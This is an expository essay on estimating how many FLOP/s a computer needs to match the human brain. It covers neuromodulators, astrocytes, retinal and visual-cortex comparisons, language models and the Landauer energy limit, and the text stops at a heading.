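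Spatial precision matters because a chemical that spreads through a region carries the same message to every cell there. Zador therefore expects such signals to add little computation, even if they are very important. But each cell may respond differently, and a model would have to calculate those responses.

Rare events take little compute to model unless each one is extremely complicated. It can be hard to tell whether an effect contributes to the brain's tasks, because an effect that researchers produce in a dish may never occur in a living brain, and they often have no way to look for it there. Even proof that it plays a role in behaviour wouldn't show how many FLOPs are needed to model it.

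Carlsmith's best guess is that none of these mechanisms adds substantially to the total. He relies mainly on his impression that computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary, and he admits that their view could come from outdated assumptions or the limits of experiments.

### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

Neuropeptides are chains of amino acids that neurons release into the space between cells. They can last for minutes and reach cells hundreds of micrometres away, roughly 10,000 times the width of the gap at a synapse. Nearly all act on receptors that start chemical reactions inside the receiving cell instead of opening an ion channel directly. Their effects begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes.

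Neurons also release neuropeptides much less often than ordinary transmitters. Carlsmith cites a 2008 review by Gareth Leng and Mike Ludwig, who calculated that a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single sac of neuropeptide. At one spike per second, that is one release about every seven minutes. If releases were this rare throughout the brain, modeling each one could take 400 FLOPs and add only one FLOP per synaptic event. But the figure comes from the pituitary gland, where nerve endings release hormones into the blood, and neurons in the cortex may behave differently.

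There is strong evidence that these chemicals affect behaviour. They can change how a neuron responds to its inputs and completely alter a circuit's output. *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling* (Chen, Duque and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which such messengers explain much of the neural activity that wiring alone cannot. A wiring diagram is therefore not enough to build a working model.

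Marblestone uses the crab's stomach circuit to explain why the additional compute might still be small. Neuromodulators put the circuit into many different states, but its fast activity within any one state is fairly easy to understand. He suggests the whole brain may be like this. If so, a computer could run an ordinary neuron model and occasionally change its settings.

### Astrocytes

Neuroscientists long believed that the brain had ten glia for every neuron. At that ratio, including glia would multiply the total by 11 if a glial cell took as much computation to model as a neuron. Better counts give a ratio of about one to one for the whole brain, although the cerebral cortex has about three glia per neuron. Kording told Carlsmith that including glia would multiply the total by two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

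Astrocytes, the star-shaped cells that make up perhaps 20% to 40% of glia, are the glia most likely to play a role in computation. They wrap around synapses, and their calcium levels rise in response to neurotransmitters. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues reported that zebrafish astrocytes accumulate evidence that the animal's efforts are failing, and then cause the fish to stop trying.

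Chen, Ahrens and colleagues traced how this signal gets back to the neurons. They held zebrafish larvae in a gel with their tails free and projected moving stripes below them. Larvae normally swim along with such stripes to hold their position. In one condition, the stripes shifted with each swim, as if the fish were moving forward. In the other, swimming had no effect on the stripes, and the larvae swam harder for a while before giving up for tens of seconds.

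Noradrenaline, a neuromodulator also called norepinephrine, drove both the extra effort and the giving up, but only the giving up depended on glia. Noradrenaline raised the calcium level in the glia, which then released the molecule ATP. Enzymes outside the cells converted the ATP into adenosine, which activated neurons that suppress swimming. A drug that blocked noradrenaline's effect on the glia made the larvae less likely to give up, without reducing their extra effort. Because the drug could also affect other cells, Chen and colleagues engineered fish whose glia pumped out calcium, and these fish gave up for less time.

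*Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar relay in slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Noradrenaline weakens synapses there. Deleting the relevant receptor from astrocytes eliminated this effect, while deleting it from neurons made no difference. When the researchers triggered noradrenaline release with light, synapses weakened within 20 seconds, then recovered within two minutes of the light going off. The study tested one type of synapse in brain slices, and the adenosine acted through a different receptor from the one in the fish, so the details probably vary across the brain.

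These experiments are strong evidence that astrocytes do more than support neurons, but they imply little extra computation. A model of noradrenaline's effects would already include the weakening of synapses. To account for these results, it would also need a delay and perhaps a running total of failed swims. One number per astrocyte, updated ten times a second, would be plenty for a process that lasts tens of seconds.

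Modeling astrocytes would take far more computation if they treated each synapse separately. They can detect activity at a single synapse, and some of their local calcium responses begin about 120 milliseconds after neurons become active. Lefton and colleagues say that one astrocyte reaches about 100,000 synapses, and Carlsmith cites an estimate of two million for humans. Nobody has shown that astrocytes adjust that many synapses independently.

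### Gap junctions and electric fields

Gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons, easily meet the speed requirement, since signals cross them in a fraction of a millisecond. They work in both directions and transmit small voltage changes as well as spikes. In the mouse retina, neurons connected this way work together to register the leading edge of a moving object.

Gap junctions are much less common than chemical synapses, but Eliasmith told Carlsmith that a model can treat one as a connection that updates at every time-step. One-millisecond steps give 1,000 updates per second. Each update takes three FLOPs, which subtract one voltage from the other, multiply the difference by the conductance and add the result to a running total. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need an average of more than 300 gap junctions each to exceed 10^17 FLOP/s.

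Pearlmutter expected gap junctions to be easy to model because they are roughly linear and involve no delay. Marblestone pointed out that modellers sometimes treat two tightly coupled neurons as one, which would reduce the computation. Larson worried that gap junctions could make a network's behaviour nearly chaotic. This might make its activity harder to predict, but at three FLOPs per update it wouldn't increase the total computation unless the model also needed shorter time-steps.

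Active neurons also create weak electric fields that affect their neighbours. In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues cut a piece of hippocampus in two and found that a wave of activity could still cross the gap, but not when they cancelled the field. Such fields typically shift a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, whereas a neuron needs a rise of about 15 millivolts to fire. In a living brain, other inputs may outweigh the effect. A field also comes from many cells and acts on many. Before raising his estimate much, Marblestone would want to know whether fields could combine signals in as many ways as synapses can.

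### What these mechanisms might add

The table below gives illustrative calculations for a brain of 1.2 litres. For diffusing chemicals and electric fields, the model divides the brain into 1.2 billion cubes, each a tenth of a millimetre wide. The number of quantities, the update rates and the FLOPs per update are guesses.

| What the model tracks | Quantities | Updates per second | FLOPs per update | Total FLOP/s |
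|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of 100 chemicals in each cube | 1.2 × 10^11 | 10 | 10 | 1.2 × 10^13 |
| Each neuron's response to 100 chemicals | 10^13 | 10 | 2 | 2 × 10^14 |
| One calcium level per astrocyte | 3 × 10^10 | 10 | 10 | 3 × 10^12 |
| A separate astrocyte signal at every synapse | 2 × 10^14 | 10 | 5 | 10^16 |
| Ten gap junctions per neuron | 10^12 | 1,000 | 3 | 3 × 10^15 |
| The electric field in each cube | 1.2 × 10^9 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.2 × 10^13 |

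Together these come to about 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range. They add little to an estimate of 10^17 FLOP/s but could greatly increase a lower one. The simple model of transmission and learning in the earlier worked example needs only 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and separate astrocyte signals at every synapse would take about 17 times as much. The extra mechanisms would be a small addition to an estimate of 10^14 or 10^15 FLOP/s only if a model can treat most of them coarsely.

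### Chemistry inside the cell

In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, Thagard (2002) argues that cognitive scientists cannot safely ignore the brain's chemistry, because considerable evidence suggests that the properties that matter for computation are not all electrical. His evidence includes the role of proteins in computation inside cells. *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023) makes a similar case and adds gene regulation. Both may be right about what an explanation of the mind should include, but that does not determine how many FLOPs the chemistry requires.

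Counting every change in a protein molecule's state as an operation is a mistake, like counting every transistor switch in a chip as an instruction. A cell has many copies of the same protein, so a model can often use their concentration instead of following each molecule. If each of 10^11 neurons contains a billion protein molecules, and each molecule changes state ten times a second, counting every change would give 10^21 operations per second.

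Carlsmith reports a lower estimate from Upinder Bhalla, who models chemical signalling in neurons. In 2014, Bhalla put chemical computation at about 10^6 "computations per second" per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 10^17 computations per second, which is at the top of Carlsmith's range if each computation takes one FLOP and above it if each takes ten. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, which leaves out the tiny granule cells, gives 1.6 × 10^16 computations per second.

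The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a computation. *Synaptic input sequence discrimination on behavioral timescales mediated by reaction-diffusion chemistry*, a 2017 study, simulated chemical reactions that respond most strongly when five neighbouring synapses become active in a particular order. A neuron with 10,000 micrometres of dendrite has room for about 5,000 such groups of synapses, which can overlap. If a sequence lasts ten seconds, the neuron can test 500 sequences per second. Across 10^11 neurons, the total would reach 10^17 FLOP/s only if each test took 2,000 FLOPs.

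The 2017 study also suggests that faster reactions involving calcium might increase the number of tests tenfold, but it does not show that neurons use this ability. In the simulation, increasing the conductance of one type of receptor tenfold along 20 micrometres of dendrite only doubled the neuron's firing rate.

Even if the chemistry inside a cell matters only through the signals the cell sends, as defenders of low estimates usually argue, getting those signals right could take a lot of computation, just as a computer can work for a year and print a single digit. Defenders of a low estimate therefore also have to argue that the chemistry is simple enough to summarise.

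There is some evidence for the general expectation that much molecular detail is unnecessary. *Volterra representation enables modeling of complex synaptic nonlinear dynamics in large-scale simulations* replaced a detailed chemical model of a synapse with one that reproduces only its response to input. The replacement took 400 steps where the original took 40,000, and it ran about 150 times as fast with 10 synapses and about 50 times as fast with 1,000. However, running time is not a count of FLOPs, and this was only one type of synapse.

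Marblestone gives another reason to expect simplicity. Genes have to build working neurons repeatedly from fairly simple instructions, and evolution has to be able to reuse those instructions for new purposes, which would be difficult if every molecule mattered. De Schutter, by contrast, told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity. Both are general expectations about biology, and neither is strong enough to rule out a computationally demanding mechanism in particular cells.

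Some researchers suggest that cells store memories in their own molecules as well as in synapses. Jonas told Carlsmith that he had heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much a neuron can store. But stored information takes no FLOPs until something reads or changes it. If each of 10^11 neurons had a million molecular values and updated them all once a minute, at 10 FLOPs each, the total would be 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Molecular memory could therefore greatly increase the storage a computer needs without raising the required speed above 10^17 FLOP/s.

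### How much hidden detail would exceed 10^17 FLOP/s

The same kind of calculation can be run backwards, to find how much hidden activity at synapses would take an estimate above Carlsmith's range. For 2 × 10^14 synapses and 5 FLOPs per update:

10^17 ÷ (2 × 10^14 × 5) = 100 updates per synapse per second

What matters is the number of hidden variables multiplied by how often each one changes:

| Updates of each variable | Variables per synapse needed to reach 10^17 FLOP/s |
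|---|---|
| Once a minute | 6,000 |
| Once every two seconds, when a spike arrives | 200 |
| Once a second | 100 |
| 10 times a second | 10 |
| 100 times a second | 1 |

If there were 10^15 synapses, one-fifth as many variables would be enough.

This threshold is not very high. A reaction that takes about a second might need ten updates per second to simulate accurately, so ten such reactions at every synapse would be enough to reach 10^17. Synapses contain more than ten kinds of molecule. Carlsmith's range therefore depends on being able to combine most of this chemistry into a few variables, or to update it only when a spike arrives. Marblestone's suggestion that a synapse might have dozens of states does not by itself push the total past the limit, since a single variable can represent them all.

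The threshold is much higher for chemistry that a whole dendritic branch shares. If the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex have 100 branches each, every branch could have 1,250 chemical variables, updated ten times a second, before the total reached 10^17 FLOP/s. To justify a much higher estimate, researchers would have to show that many chemical quantities vary independently from one synapse to the next, change within a second or so, and affect what the neuron does.

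## Scaling up from brain functions that machines perform

The functional method avoids most of the questions about dendrites, glia and chemistry. The estimator picks a job that some part of the brain does, checks that a machine does it equally well, measures the machine's FLOP/s and scales up:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s of the machine × (size of the whole brain ÷ size of the part)

If a program needs 10^11 FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 FLOP/s. The machine's speed is easy to measure, but it is much harder to decide whether the machine does everything that part of the brain does, and whether to measure the part's size by weight, number of neurons or something else. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight than his counts of synaptic events, largely for these reasons.

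### Moravec's retina

The retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is part of the brain, but researchers can reach it easily and its job is unusually clear. Photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals, several kinds of cell process these signals, and about a million ganglion cells send the results down the optic nerve. Moravec, a roboticist, had experience with programs that do similar things to video images. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, calculates as follows:

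1. Each ganglion cell reports on one patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (motion). One image therefore takes a million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions per detection, or 10^8 per image.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so it needs about 10^14 instructions per second.

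An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, since some instructions only move or compare numbers, but the difference matters little compared with the other uncertainties.

The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain, is the least secure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled the same retina figure by number of neurons and got 10^13 instructions per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and the estimate rose to 10^14. By his count the retina has 100 million neurons, so each accounts for ten instructions per second. Scaling by volume gives each of the brain's 10^11 neurons 1,000 instructions per second, which assumes that the average brain neuron does 100 times as much computation as a retinal one. That is plausible for a large pyramidal cell, but most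 of the brain's neurons are tiny granule cells.

Moravec accepts that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Izhikevich's simple model takes 13 times as many FLOPs. Moravec's figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons without simulating any of them. Similarly, Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rates brains by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. The 10^14 estimate therefore depends on someone writing programs for the rest of the brain that are as efficient as his edge detectors.

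The retina also detects more than edges and motion. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025) puts the number of ganglion cell types at about 40. Some respond when an object moves differently from its background, but not when the whole scene shifts, as it does whenever the eyes move. Others respond more strongly to approaching surfaces than to receding ones, or fire near the leading edge of a moving object, which makes up for the slowness of the photoreceptors.

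These extra functions do not add outputs, because the optic nerve has only a million fibres, but each output may take more than 100 instructions. Ten images a second may also be too few, since Moravec acknowledged that people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. With 1,000 instructions per output and 50 images a second, the retina would need 5 × 10^10 instructions per second and the brain 5 × 10^15.

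### Choosing the scaling factor

Carlsmith compares several ways of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. These methods give results that differ by up to a factor of 1,000 when applied to Moravec's original retinal estimate of 10^9 calculations per second.

| Basis for scaling | Whole brain ÷ retina | Estimate for the brain (calculations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
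| Energy use | About 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

The range for mass arises because Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, while Sarpeshkar's figures for its area and thickness imply 0.4 grams. The range for neurons depends on whether one includes the photoreceptors, which make up most of the retina's cells.

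Sandberg prefers to scale by the number of neurons, because the two tissues differ too much in structure for their volumes to be comparable. Moravec replied that the brain can shrink its neurons while using the same total energy and materials, so counting neurons can mislead. Both have a point, but the count is especially misleading for the brain because about 80% of its neurons are granule cells, which have very few inputs. Leaving them out would cut the neuron factor to between 200 and 2,000.

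One reason to scale by the number of synapses is that synaptic events make up so much of the mechanistic estimate. But this treats synapses in the retina and the cortex as equally active. Most neurons in the retina do not spike but release transmitter continuously, in amounts that vary with their voltage, whereas a typical synapse in the cortex receives a spike about once a second or less. Scaling by energy use partly corrects for this, because active tissue uses more energy, and it gives a much lower figure. That figure may be too low, because the retina also uses energy to detect light, which the rest of the brain doesn't do.

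The rest of the brain may also do more computation for its size than the retina does. The retina is probably less plastic, and it has fewer connections and feedback loops than the cortex. Learning alone could make a large difference, since it multiplied the total by six in the earlier worked example. Moravec argued instead that the retina has probably evolved to do more computation for its size than average brain tissue, because vision matters so much to survival. Several retina experts told Carlsmith that they were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

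### Networks fitted to retinal cells

More recent models of the retina need far more arithmetic than Moravec estimated. Batty and colleagues (2017) and Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict how ganglion cells respond to natural scenes. Batty's network, trained on primate cells, captured about 80% of the variance that a model could explain. Maheswaranathan's, trained on salamander cells, reached a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses. The cells' own variability limits this correlation to about 0.8.

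Batty's network takes in a patch of 31 by 31 pixels, or 961 numbers. Its first layer has 50 units, which combine the pixels with the layer's own 50 previous outputs. Its second layer also has 50 units, each with 100 inputs:

(961 + 50) × 50 + 100 × 50 = 55,550 multiplications, and about as many additions

Each step covers 0.83 milliseconds, so the network needs about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assigns this entire amount to a single ganglion cell, 100,000 times Moravec's figure per cell. At that rate, a million ganglion cells need 10^14 FLOP/s.

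For the salamander network, the estimate per cell depends on how many cells share the network. The whole network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and predicting another cell's response adds computation only in the last layer. With ten cells, as in a typical experiment, each accounts for 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. With 2,500 cells, one for each pixel of the input, the figure falls to 9 × 10^6. Carlsmith uses roughly the lower figure, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole retina, but says he has no clear way to choose the number of cells. Batty's network was also shared between cells, so assigning all of its computation to one cell probably overstates the requirement.

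Applying the scaling factors in the table to these networks gives estimates between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith counts this as weak evidence that the brain needs more than his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

This evidence is weak partly because the size of the retina networks reflects their builders' choices, and nobody has shown that a smaller network would do worse. The networks also predict the cells' responses in more detail than the rest of the brain may need. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 can process ten colour pictures a second using about 10^10 FLOP/s, half as much as the salamander network. Each picture contains 60 times as many numbers as that network's input, and the classifier also names the object in it.

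Meister describes a much simpler model that accounts for most of what the retina is known to do. Bipolar cells, which connect the photoreceptors to the ganglion cells, each take a weighted sum of the light over a small area and the recent past. This sum passes through a simple function that typically cuts off values below a threshold. Each ganglion cell then adds up the outputs of many bipolar cells. Some versions add inhibition from another class of cells. Different weights produce the different kinds of ganglion cell, including those that respond to approaching surfaces.

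The following calculation, with round illustrative numbers, shows roughly what such a model might need. Suppose there are 10 million bipolar cells, each of which weights 100 points of the image at 2 FLOPs per point and needs another 20 FLOPs for its time course. A million ganglion cells then add up 100 bipolar cells each, at 3 FLOPs per input:

10^7 × 220 + 10^6 × 300 = 2.5 × 10^9 FLOPs per update

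At 100 updates a second, the retina needs 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is 250 times Moravec's figure, but 1/40 of the salamander network's and 1/400 of Batty's. Scaling by Moravec's factor of 100,000 gives 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain.

The simplest versions of Meister's model leave out some real effects, such as the way cells adjust to large changes in brightness, and deep networks predict responses to natural scenes better than simple models of this type. But Meister's model treats most cells as point neurons and still explains most of the phenomena of interest. The starburst amacrine cell is an exception, because its dendritic branches each seem to detect motion separately, but a modeller can treat each branch as an extra unit. Detailed models of single cells have mostly proved unnecessary in the one part of the brain that researchers understand well.

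### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Signals from the eye travel through a relay to the primary visual cortex (V1) and then to a series of other visual areas. Image classifiers seem to do part of what these areas do. They sort pictures into 1,000 categories with roughly human accuracy, and units in their early layers respond to edges at particular angles, as many V1 neurons do. Cadena and colleagues (2019) used a classifier's internal features to predict the activity of V1 neurons in monkeys and captured 51.6% of the variance that a model could explain. However, a three-layer network trained directly on recordings of those neurons captured 49.8%, so the match does not show that V1 is classifying images.

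Scaling up requires knowing how much of the brain performs the same task as the classifier. Meister puts V1 at about a billion neurons, roughly 6% of the 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. If EfficientNet-B2 did everything V1 does, matching the whole cortex would take only 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s.

But V1 does much more. In mice, its activity also reflects the animal's own movements and where it thinks it is in a maze. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 monkey neurons, and the picture accounted for at least 15% of the variation in firing in only 166 of them. Visual cortex also learns, fills in gaps in a moving scene and helps build a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Kate Storrs, who studies vision, told Carlsmith that naming the main object in an image is a tiny part of what the visual system can do.

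The result then depends almost entirely on a guess about that part:

| Share of V1's work that the classifier does | FLOP/s for the cortex |
|---|---|
| All of it | 1.6 × 10^11 |
| 1% | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| 0.01% | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| 0.0001% | 1.6 × 10^17 |

The classifier may not fully match people even at naming objects. By one estimate, people can distinguish 30,000 kinds of objects, far more than the 1,000 categories in the standard test. In 2019 Barbu and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs of objects in less typical positions and settings, and the classifiers' accuracy dropped by 40 to 45%. If matching human vision took a network 100 times as large, every figure in the table would rise by the same factor.

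Carlsmith treats the comparison between classifiers and the visual cortex as only weak evidence that his main range isn't much too low. That seems fair. Even after multiplying the classifier's FLOP/s by ten, the total would exceed the top of that range, 10^17 FLOP/s, only if the classifier did less than about one sixty-thousandth of V1's work.

### Hearing, movement, speech and translation

Kurzweil applied the method to two other parts of the brain in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Lloyd Watts, who modelled the auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes about 10^11 calculations per second. Kurzweil attributed this task to about 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which gives 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain. He also cited a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum that used about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. Multiplying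 this by 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 for the whole brain.

The auditory estimate is the better example of the method because it starts from a task that both people and machines can do. The cerebellar estimate is close to a mechanistic one, since it multiplies the computation needed to simulate one neuron by the number of neurons. It could also be too low for the cortex, because most cerebellar neurons have few inputs.

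In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler compared machines with the brain on vision, speech recognition and translation to see whether the results agreed. For speech, he used Baidu's Deep Speech 2, which transcribed speech about as well as people while using about 10^9 FLOP/s. He estimated that recognising speech takes about a thousandth of the brain, which puts the whole brain at 10^12 FLOP/s. AI Impacts reports that he concluded from these comparisons that the brain's "basic functional capacity" is less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

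That conclusion leaves a wide margin for error, since Drexler's share for speech could be 1,000 times too high before the estimate reached 10^15. Agreement across several tasks also makes it less likely that one example has distorted the result. But the comparisons could all be wrong in the same direction. A program that transcribes speech does not have to understand it, remember it or notice that the speaker is annoyed, and the brain areas that process speech may contribute to all of these. Classifiers and translation programs leave out about as much of what people do.

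### Language models

Large language models allow a comparison with a much wider range of human work. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones, which becomes significant when the text is very long.

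Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 49 billion active parameters. Generating one token then takes about 9.8 × 10^10 FLOPs. A person talking at 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens a minute, or 3.3 per second. To keep up, the model needs:

3.3 tokens per second × 9.8 × 10^10 FLOPs = 3.3 × 10^11 FLOP/s

This is about a three-hundredth of the rated peak performance of a V100 chip from 2017. For harder problems, a fairer estimate counts the tokens the model uses to reason before it answers. If it writes 108,000 tokens on a problem that takes a person an hour, it uses 30 tokens per second of the person's time, which requires 2.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

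Neuroscientists have no agreed figure for the share of the brain that does the same work, so the table shows a range.

| Share of the brain's work | Talking (3.3 tokens per second) | Reasoning (30 tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3 × 10^11 | 2.9 × 10^12 |
| 10% | 3.3 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^13 |
| 1% | 3.3 × 10^13 | 2.9 × 10^14 |
| 0.1% | 3.3 × 10^14 | 2.9 × 10^15 |

A low share makes sense if one sees the model as a machine for producing sentences. But language models also recall facts, translate, write computer programs and solve advanced mathematics problems, and a person doing these things uses far more of the brain than its language areas. Someone who attributes more of a person's abilities to the model should therefore use a higher share, which lowers the estimate for the whole brain.

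On the other hand, a text model cannot catch a ball, cook a meal or perform surgery, and much of the brain helps to control the body and interpret what the eyes see. The model also does not normally change its weights as it works. It can use the text it is given, but a person who spends a month in a new job also changes the connections in her brain. A fair comparison would have to include the FLOPs needed for that kind of learning, though not the training compute that produced the model.

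These models' abilities are also uneven. The same system may outperform most people at mathematics but fail at a task that any adult would find easy. There is no single point at which it becomes "as good as a person", so an estimator should pick particular tasks and count only those the system does reliably.

The estimates also depend on the model's number of active parameters. Developers of the most capable models generally don't publish this number, so an estimator has to use a weaker model or guess. If a model needed ten times as many active parameters to match people on the chosen tasks, every figure in the table would be ten times higher. The estimates would then run from about 3 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, still below the top of Carlsmith's range.

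### When machines and brains differ in efficiency

The functional method assumes that a given amount of brain tissue is equivalent to about the same number of FLOP/s whatever task it performs. This assumption can fail badly, as it does for arithmetic. The person with a pencil in the earlier example performs 0.01 FLOP/s. Even if this used only a thousandth of her brain, scaling up would give an estimate of 10 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is absurdly low because neurons are very poorly suited to long multiplication.

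Vision is a better basis for an estimate than arithmetic because animals have depended on it for hundreds of millions of years, so the brain probably does it efficiently. Language is much more recent, and reading and writing are more recent still. If the brain does these newer tasks inefficiently, a computer that matches it at writing could need many times more FLOP/s to match it at seeing or moving.

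The estimate can also be too high, because a machine may use far more arithmetic than the job needs, as the networks fitted to retinal cells probably do. Its FLOP/s are still enough for that job, but scaling them up also scales up the excess. More efficient software can then lower the estimate for the brain even when there is no new evidence about neurons.

Estimators are also limited to tasks that machines already perform, which tend to be the ones that need the least computing power. Moravec could use edge detection in the 1980s because his computers could run it, if slowly, but he could not use conversation because no program could hold one. If the remaining human abilities are the hardest to reproduce, the functional method will give figures that are too low. Language models weaken this objection because they perform many tasks that once seemed out of reach, but it still applies to physical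 skills and to learning over months and years.

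## Setting an upper limit from the brain's energy use

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information, which limits how much a 20-watt machine can erase each second. The limit method uses this to set an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. The method is appealing because it seems to work whatever neurons turn out to be doing. The physics is well established, but the minimum applies to erasing bits, and the conversion from bit erasures to FLOP/s is open to dispute.

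Some other physical limits are too high to be useful. Carlsmith mentions Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram laptop could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, at which point its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion.

### From watts to erased bits

In 1961, Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published the principle that erasing information gives off a minimum amount of heat. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1. The cell no longer shows which value it held, but the laws of physics never merge two microscopic states into one, so the difference must survive as extra disorder in the surroundings. The computer creates that disorder by giving off heat. The least heat per erased bit, called the Landauer limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about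 0.693.

The physicist Jess Riedel told Carlsmith that the relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, because the brain's heat has to leave through them. Their temperature is about 310 kelvins, even on a cold day.

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21 joules) = 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second

*Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) also assumes 20 watts but gives a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 erasures per second, more than twice as high, because it uses a lower energy per bit, 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. Sandberg doesn't show how he calculated this energy, but he seems to have used the base-10 logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm. At 310 kelvins, this mistake gives 1.29 × 10^-21 joules and 1.55 × 10^22 erasures per second, which round to his two figures. The correct limit is therefore about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

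The choice of power figure affects the limit about as much as this slip does. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) gives a detailed breakdown of the brain's energy supply, and *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) summarises its figures. The brain takes in glucose at a rate equivalent to 17.0 watts. About 11% of this goes unburned and 8.89 watts escape as heat, which leaves about 6.19 watts in the form of ATP, the molecule that powers the cell's work. If only ATP can drive computation, the limit falls to 2 × 10^21 erasures per second. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses only the 3.66 watts that it attributes to electrical activity in the cortex, and calculates a limit of 1.2 × 10^21.

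The upper limit should also count energy that the brain uses at rest, because a person doing a task may depend on activity that was already going on. According to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025), a review of brain-imaging studies found that a brain doing an active task uses just 5% more energy than a resting one, so counting only the added energy could set the limit far too low.

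### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary FLOP takes two n-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least n bits unless the machine saves one of the inputs. For 8-bit numbers, 20 watts would allow at most 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s. This is close to 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith puts the chance that 10^21 is too low at less than 10%.

Real circuits erase more than this because they also discard information at intermediate steps. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four input pairs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the loss at N bits for an ideal circuit working with N-bit numbers, or more realistically N log N. Carlsmith cites a 2011 study in which the most efficient digital multiplier erased 8n² bits, and an estimate that an 8-bit multiplier contains about 3,000 transistors, each of which erases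 roughly one bit when it switches.

| Type of 8-bit operation | Bits erased | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal circuit | 8 | 8 × 10^20 |
| N log N (base 2) | 24 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Efficient digital multiplier | 512 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| 3,000 transistors, each switching once | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

The lowest figure describes a wasteful kind of chip, so it limits the brain's computation only if the brain is just as wasteful, even though it would be the most informative limit. An analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit quantities with four to eight transistors, and the brain may have shortcuts of its own.

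Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy to make the point. Suppose each brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builder learns that the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the old bridge were made of brick, she could conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough. But it is made of steel, which may need hardly any mortar, so she can't draw that conclusion.

The limit therefore also assumes that the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a machine would need to replace it. No law of physics guarantees this. The philosopher David Wallace gave Carlsmith the example of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a known product. The product fixes the two primes, so finding them loses no information and need not erase any bits, yet for large numbers it takes a huge amount of arithmetic.

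A programmer can make any computation reversible, so that the input can always be recovered from the output. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards, which clears the intermediate results without erasing information. This takes extra time and memory. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that early proofs required either quadratically more memory or exponentially more time in certain models of computation. Carlsmith's understanding, from his conversations with experts, is that the overhead is fairly manageable.

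Christiano therefore rejects any upper limit based only on the energy needed to erase information. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, he imagines proteins that directly multiply large matrices, the main operation in deep learning. Landauer's principle would require those multiplications to be reversible, but reversible ones are just as useful. If evolution had found such proteins, brains might have relied on them from the start.

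### Why the limit probably holds anyway

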